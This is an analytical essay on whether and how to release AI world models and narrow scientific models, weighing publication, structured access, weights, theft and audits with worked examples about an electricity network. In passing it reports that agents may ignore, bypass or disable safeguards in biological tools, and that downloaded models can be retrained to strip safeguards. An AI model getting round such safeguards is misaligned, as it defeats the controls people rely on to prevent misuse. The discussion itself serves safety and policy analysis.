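General agents can combine models even if nobody provides a common language. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, argues that an agent and a set of specialized biological tools may together have capabilities that are not apparent in either alone. Agents can help people choose tools, translate their inputs and outputs, and interpret the results. The brief cites a RAND assessment in which agents could already do some of the initial work of selecting and operating tools, but much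 of the rest of its argument is expectation based on conversations with experts. Trump and colleagues likewise suggest that the riskiest future systems may be ones that link ordinary-looking steps, which traditional oversight has often examined one at a time.

A narrow model used to be of limited value to someone without the expertise to operate it, but a capable agent can now supply some of that expertise. This is a strong argument against judging a model's danger by its coverage. Models can also be starting points for other models. Dave Burke, Arc Institute's chief technology officer, compares Evo 2 to an operating system kernel on which people can build many applications.

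The argument doesn't show that every narrow model is dangerous, however. An agent can't move a hurricane, even if it combines a forecast with many other tools. The forecast would mostly help the agent time a harmful plan, whereas a model of the network would give it the means to carry the plan out.

### Whether joined models remain inspectable

A supporter of ARIA's approach could reply that people can inspect models joined in a common formal language, but can't easily inspect connections that an agent makes as it works. Dalrymple required the language to be readable because teams of people would have to audit the models. Ammann wants the software to keep a history of changes and, when two pieces of work conflict, identify the constraint that one violates.

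In the network example, engineers might have a proof that three lines are enough if demand stays at or below 150 MW. The weather and household models together allow demand to reach 165 MW. When someone joins them to the network model, the software can report that the proof's assumption no longer holds. An agent that copied figures between separate tools might use the proof without checking that assumption. Since agents can join models anyway, a language that makes the connections visible may reduce accidents without adding much to what attackers can do.

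The reply has technical limits. The 2024 thesis listed as an open research question whether proofs about a system's parts could yield a proof about the whole. ARIA's language also has to accommodate neural networks, so people might be able to read the connections between a joined model's components but not the components themselves. For example, an auditor could see that Centaur's predictions feed into the network model without knowing why Centaur made them.

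Inspection also depends on who joins the models. A utility can have its combined model audited, but a saboteur can avoid an audit by joining models on his own computer. For biological tools, Frontier Model Forum reports experimental work suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. It recommends coordinating safeguards across the agent, the tools and the surrounding infrastructure, and screening orders for synthetic DNA, since a harmful design has to become a physical object before it can hurt anyone. The equivalent on the electricity network is the interlock that stops anyone from opening two switches, whatever models they used to choose them.

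A funder should therefore assess a narrow model together with the tools its likely users already have. For a network model, those tools now include an excellent weather forecaster, because Google DeepMind has made the code and weights of WeatherNext Cyclones freely available.

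## What to release, to whom, and whether it can be taken back

Google DeepMind could not take back WeatherNext Cyclones if someone found a harmful use for it, because people may already have downloaded the weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. This hardly matters for a storm forecaster, but it would matter a great deal for an exact model of a city's electricity network. The team that built such a model could still publish its proof software and keep its data private, or let engineers query the model without downloading it.

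### The parts of a project

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication makes the most difference to people who can use a result but could not have discovered it themselves. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A simple formula captures the idea:

gain from publication = P(can use the result) × P(would not have found it otherwise)

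Suppose a paper describes a faster way to search for switching sequences that cause blackouts. A reader's gain from the paper is the chance that he could use the method multiplied by the chance that he would not have invented it himself. An amateur has a 5 per cent chance of being able to use it and no chance of inventing it, so his gain is 0.05. A skilled criminal group has a 60 per cent chance of using it and a 10 per cent chance of inventing it, so its gain is 0.54. A foreign intelligence agency could certainly use it, but has an 80 per cent chance of inventing it anyway, so its gain is only 0.2. If the team also released a finished program, the amateur's chance of using the method might rise to 50 per cent, which would raise his gain to 0.5, almost as much as the criminal group's.

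Shevlane and Dafoe expect scientific insights to help experts most, code to help less skilled people, and weights to help those who can't afford to train a model. The table extends their reasoning to the other parts of a world-model project.

| Part | Who gains most | How fast others could reproduce it | Can the owner take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and theorems | Experts who had not yet found them | Anything from weeks to many years | No |
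| Specifications | Auditors and operators of similar systems | Quickly, unless they rest on private knowledge | No |
| Checking software | People who have something to prove | Quickly, since free proof checkers exist | No, but the owner can publish corrections |
| Training code | Teams with data and computers but few engineers | Often within months, given a detailed paper | No |
| Data | Teams that can train models but can't take the measurements | Quickly if the data are on the web, perhaps never if they are confidential | No |
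| Weights | People who can't afford to train a model | Depends on the data and the cost of training | No |
| Access through a service | People without the hardware or skill to run the model | Depends on the model behind it | Yes, except for answers already given |

Withholding weights gains little time if the data are public. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version the same year. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, cites a 2024 estimate that models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months. An exact model of a utility's network would be much harder to copy, because only the utility has the drawings.

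Publishing a specification is usually safer than publishing a model, but it shows attackers what the gatekeeper doesn't check. If the specification forbids only overloaded power lines, an attacker can see that the gatekeeper wouldn't stop him from disconnecting a village served by a single line. The villagers can also see this gap and ask the utility to fix it.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

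During the GPT-2 debate, many AI researchers borrowed arguments from computer security, where people who discover a software flaw often tell the maker first and the public later. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that this practice often helps defenders. Attackers may well find the flaw anyway, the maker can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates can install it on every computer.

Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only completely effective remedy was to replace the whole lock system. A centrifuge design helps a country make a nuclear weapon but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI research to favour defenders less than computer security does, because many AI attacks exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals used artificial speech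 to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognizing one another by voice.

Their framework compares what a publication adds for attackers with what it adds for defenders. Here are its main factors applied to an exact model of a private network and to a general-purpose proof checker:

| Factor | Exact network model | Proof checker |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Probably not, because the data are confidential | Yes, because Lean and others are free |
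| Could attackers use it? | Yes, with a simple search program | Only if they also have a model or the code of their target |
| Would publication bring in more defenders? | A few outside experts | Many programmers who have software to verify |
| Does a fix exist? | Sometimes, such as an interlock or a spare line | Often, because programmers can rewrite faulty code |
| How fast can the fix spread? | Slowly, because engineers have to install equipment | Often quickly, through software updates |

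The factors favour publishing the checker but sharing the network model only with people who can protect the network, since an outside expert who found a dangerous pair of switches could not install the interlock herself.

It is harder to decide whether to publish a gatekeeper based on a neural network, because attackers can practise against a copy. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model that writes fake news articles and can also detect them. When researchers removed the articles the detector caught, it had more trouble with the rest, unless they trained it on many of the new articles. Someone with a copy of a gatekeeper could similarly generate thousands of plans and keep only those it wrongly allows. A formal proof checker is less vulnerable to this attack, since an attacker gains nothing from a valid proof of a true statement about a well-defended system.

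Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that another research group will soon publish the same result. They count the chance that attackers will discover it themselves, but they want researchers to set aside what other researchers might publish and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule is stricter than the one funders use when they count only how many months sooner a project brings a danger. It seems right when a few organizations hold the necessary data, because they can realistically agree to keep it private. The case for it is weaker for general video models, because many competing companies can train them whatever one safety group decides.

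The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of open science. Publishing could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worthwhile.

### Access through a service

Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that leaving out parts of a release is a poor way to control what people do with the rest. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Some users couldn't use it at all, while others found substitute code online and had the complete chatbot.

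His alternative, structured access, lets people use a model without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. The developer usually keeps the weights on its own servers and sets two kinds of limits. Use controls determine who may query the model and for what purpose. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or making a version that lacks the use controls. An operator of the network model could let a utility's engineers test planned repairs, record every query, and close the account of anyone who kept searching for ways to cause blackouts. It could also tighten the rules later if someone found a new kind of attack.

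Being able to change the rules of access later can justify accepting a smaller benefit. Suppose publishing a model's weights would prevent £10 million of accident damage a year, while offering the model as a service to fewer users would prevent £7 million. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that after one year attackers will discover a use for the model that causes £50 million of damage a year. If that happens, the operator can close the service but can't recall the weights.

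| Over ten years | Open weights | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented | £100m | £63.7m |
| Expected damage from attacks | £45m | £0 |
| Expected net benefit | £55m | £63.7m |

Publishing the weights is the better option if the chance of a harmful discovery is below about 8 per cent. This calculation relies on the optimistic assumptions that the operator notices the danger at once and that nobody has copied the model.

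A hosted service also doesn't work for users who need the model offline. Shevlane gives the example of driverless cars, which can't depend on a strong internet connection. A gatekeeper at a substation may also have to work after a storm cuts its communications. For models that run on users' own computers, developers can encrypt the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key, or design the network so that small changes to its weights ruin its performance. Shevlane still calls controlling a model on someone else's computer "an uphill struggle".

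### Theft and imitation

Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the restrictions its owner enforces, and the owner can't switch off the stolen copy. A small safety organization that can't protect its servers from a hostile government should plan as if that government will get the model. The organization might leave the most dangerous data out of training, or not build the model at all.

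A user who can't steal the weights may still train an imitation on the model's answers. Shevlane recommends quotas, which work well against a person with one account. With a quota of 1,000 queries a day per account, collecting 10 million predictions would take 27 years with one account but only ten days with 1,000 accounts. Quotas therefore depend on identity checks to stop one person from opening many accounts, even if users see only verdicts.

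The model card for Qwen-AgentWorld, the language world model from the Chinese company Alibaba, states that its training used no answers from outside services. Readers cannot check this, because the later stages of training used the company's internal records.

### Secrecy and outside audits

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a model is safe. If a utility publishes a proof certificate for its controller but keeps the network model secret, outsiders cannot check the line limits the proof depends on. CFG reports that some developers publish weights because they believe public scrutiny finds more safety problems than internal testing alone.

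Publishing the weights doesn't guarantee useful scrutiny. In 2025 Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 language models without publishing an assessment of them under its own safety framework. Outsiders could examine the models but could not see how Meta had decided that releasing them was safe.

The argument for secrecy is that publication gives everyone permanent access, when an auditor may need it for only a few weeks. CFG points out that people can cheaply retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to a new task, and standard tests often miss the change.

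Shevlane suggests ways for outsiders to inspect a model without getting a copy. A researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model's internal workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. Approved researchers could get deeper access if they promised not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. He compares this limited disclosure to a sniffer dog, which reveals whether a bag contains explosives but not what else is inside. It is still unclear how much detail researchers can safely see. They also have to trust that the developer ran the test on the model it uses, so an inspector with access to the servers would provide stronger evidence than results sent back by the developer.

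Another objection to structured access is that it gives developers too much power over who may use AI. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that a shared platform could host models from many developers under common standards. He also doubts that giving everyone a technology makes power more equal. An employee can't install a workplace surveillance system and use it on her boss, even if the software is free. This argument is persuasive for surveillance but less so for defensive tools. A small utility that can't get a checking tool is less well protected, even if larger companies use the tool responsibly.

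A confidential audit still seems the better compromise for models of private infrastructure, especially if the checking software is open so that outsiders can test it. Secrecy is less justified for a general model trained on public data, since others can rebuild it.

### MIRI's policy of not publishing by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, decided to keep ideas secret too. MIRI's *2018 update* announced that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

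One reason was that MIRI could not predict where its ideas would lead. Nate Soares, who endorsed the announcement, compared two branches of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower bounds on a result, which makes computer calculations more trustworthy without making them faster. Probability theory alone can't recognize a picture of a cat, but it was central to developing machine learning. If MIRI's research resembled interval arithmetic, MIRI should publish it widely, but if it resembled probability theory, publishing it might also speed up the development of dangerous AI. Theoretical work on world models raises the same problem, since a better method for estimating a model's errors can improve both a gatekeeper and a planner.

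MIRI also thought secrecy would help its researchers think. Some had been holding back from whole areas of research because they had not yet worked out whether an idea might be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely in closed sessions, because they could share an idea with colleagues and decide later whether to publish it. Soares added that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and took a long time to write up.

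He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get feedback from other scientists, and show donors that its work deserved support. Others might also waste time rediscovering results that MIRI already had. He still expected the policy to speed up research overall.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI's retreat from open publication the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing openly. Six months later, MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported that research had "continued apace" and that recruitment was increasingly successful. MIRI had gained three research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and expected to make at least six hires by the end of 2019.

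This suggests that the policy did not immediately stop recruitment, but it is weak evidence of a benefit. The period began about a year before the announcement, and MIRI was making a special effort to recruit during it. Outsiders could not check whether research had sped up, because most of the results were secret. An organization that adopts a similar policy could ask a few independent scientists to review its private work each year and publish their judgement of its progress.

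### How makers have released current world models

Several of the leading world models can be downloaded. Nvidia released Cosmos 3 in June 2026 with its code, weights, synthetic training data and a set of tests. *Cosmos 3* (2026) gives the aim as "to accelerate open research and deployment" of AI for machines such as robots and vehicles. The release includes a ready-made policy for controlling a robot, so users don't have to connect the predictor to a planner. This policy scored 39.7 on one robot benchmark, compared with 28.1 for π0.5, an open rival.

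In November Nvidia added code and weights for simulators that respond as a user or agent acts. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes versions for robot arms, for driving, and for converting a simulator's output into realistic video. Nvidia presents them as a foundation for training and testing.

Qwen offers the weights of a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen-AgentWorld for download. Featherless' *Qwen-AgentWorld-35B-A3B* (2026), a hosting company's page, lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows modification and commercial use. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes the aim of the research as building stronger general agents. Qwen's model card reports that the downloadable version averages 56.4 on the company's prediction benchmark and a 397-billion-parameter version averages 58.7, so releasing only the smaller model would hold back little predictive power.

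Others soon copied and adapted the Qwen weights. Unsloth's *Qwen-AgentWorld-35B-A3B-GGUF* is a converted copy with instructions for connecting it to OpenClaw, an AI assistant people can run on their own computers. Deleting Qwen's original file would not remove this copy.

Meta also released the weights of V-JEPA 2. Assran and colleagues turned this predictor into a planner using robot recordings from Droid, a widely used dataset, so someone who downloads the weights can also get the data to do the same.

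Google DeepMind gives away WeatherNext Cyclones but offers Genie 4 by subscription. This fits the difference in what an agent could do with the two models, but a subscription also earns money, so the choice doesn't by itself show that safety was the reason.

Published safety assessments are much harder to find than published weights. Nvidia's two technical reports and the Qwen-AgentWorld paper list no section on misuse or release safety in their tables of contents, and Qwen's model card has no such section either. Nvidia does warn users to validate its interactive simulators independently before relying on them, but that warning covers accidents caused by inaccurate predictions, not the use of accurate predictions to cause harm.

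Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model for safety-critical use, so developers who want to publish an assessment would have to design much of it themselves. They could at least measure how much a new model helps a planner with a harmful goal, and they should do so before releasing the weights, while they can still act on the result.
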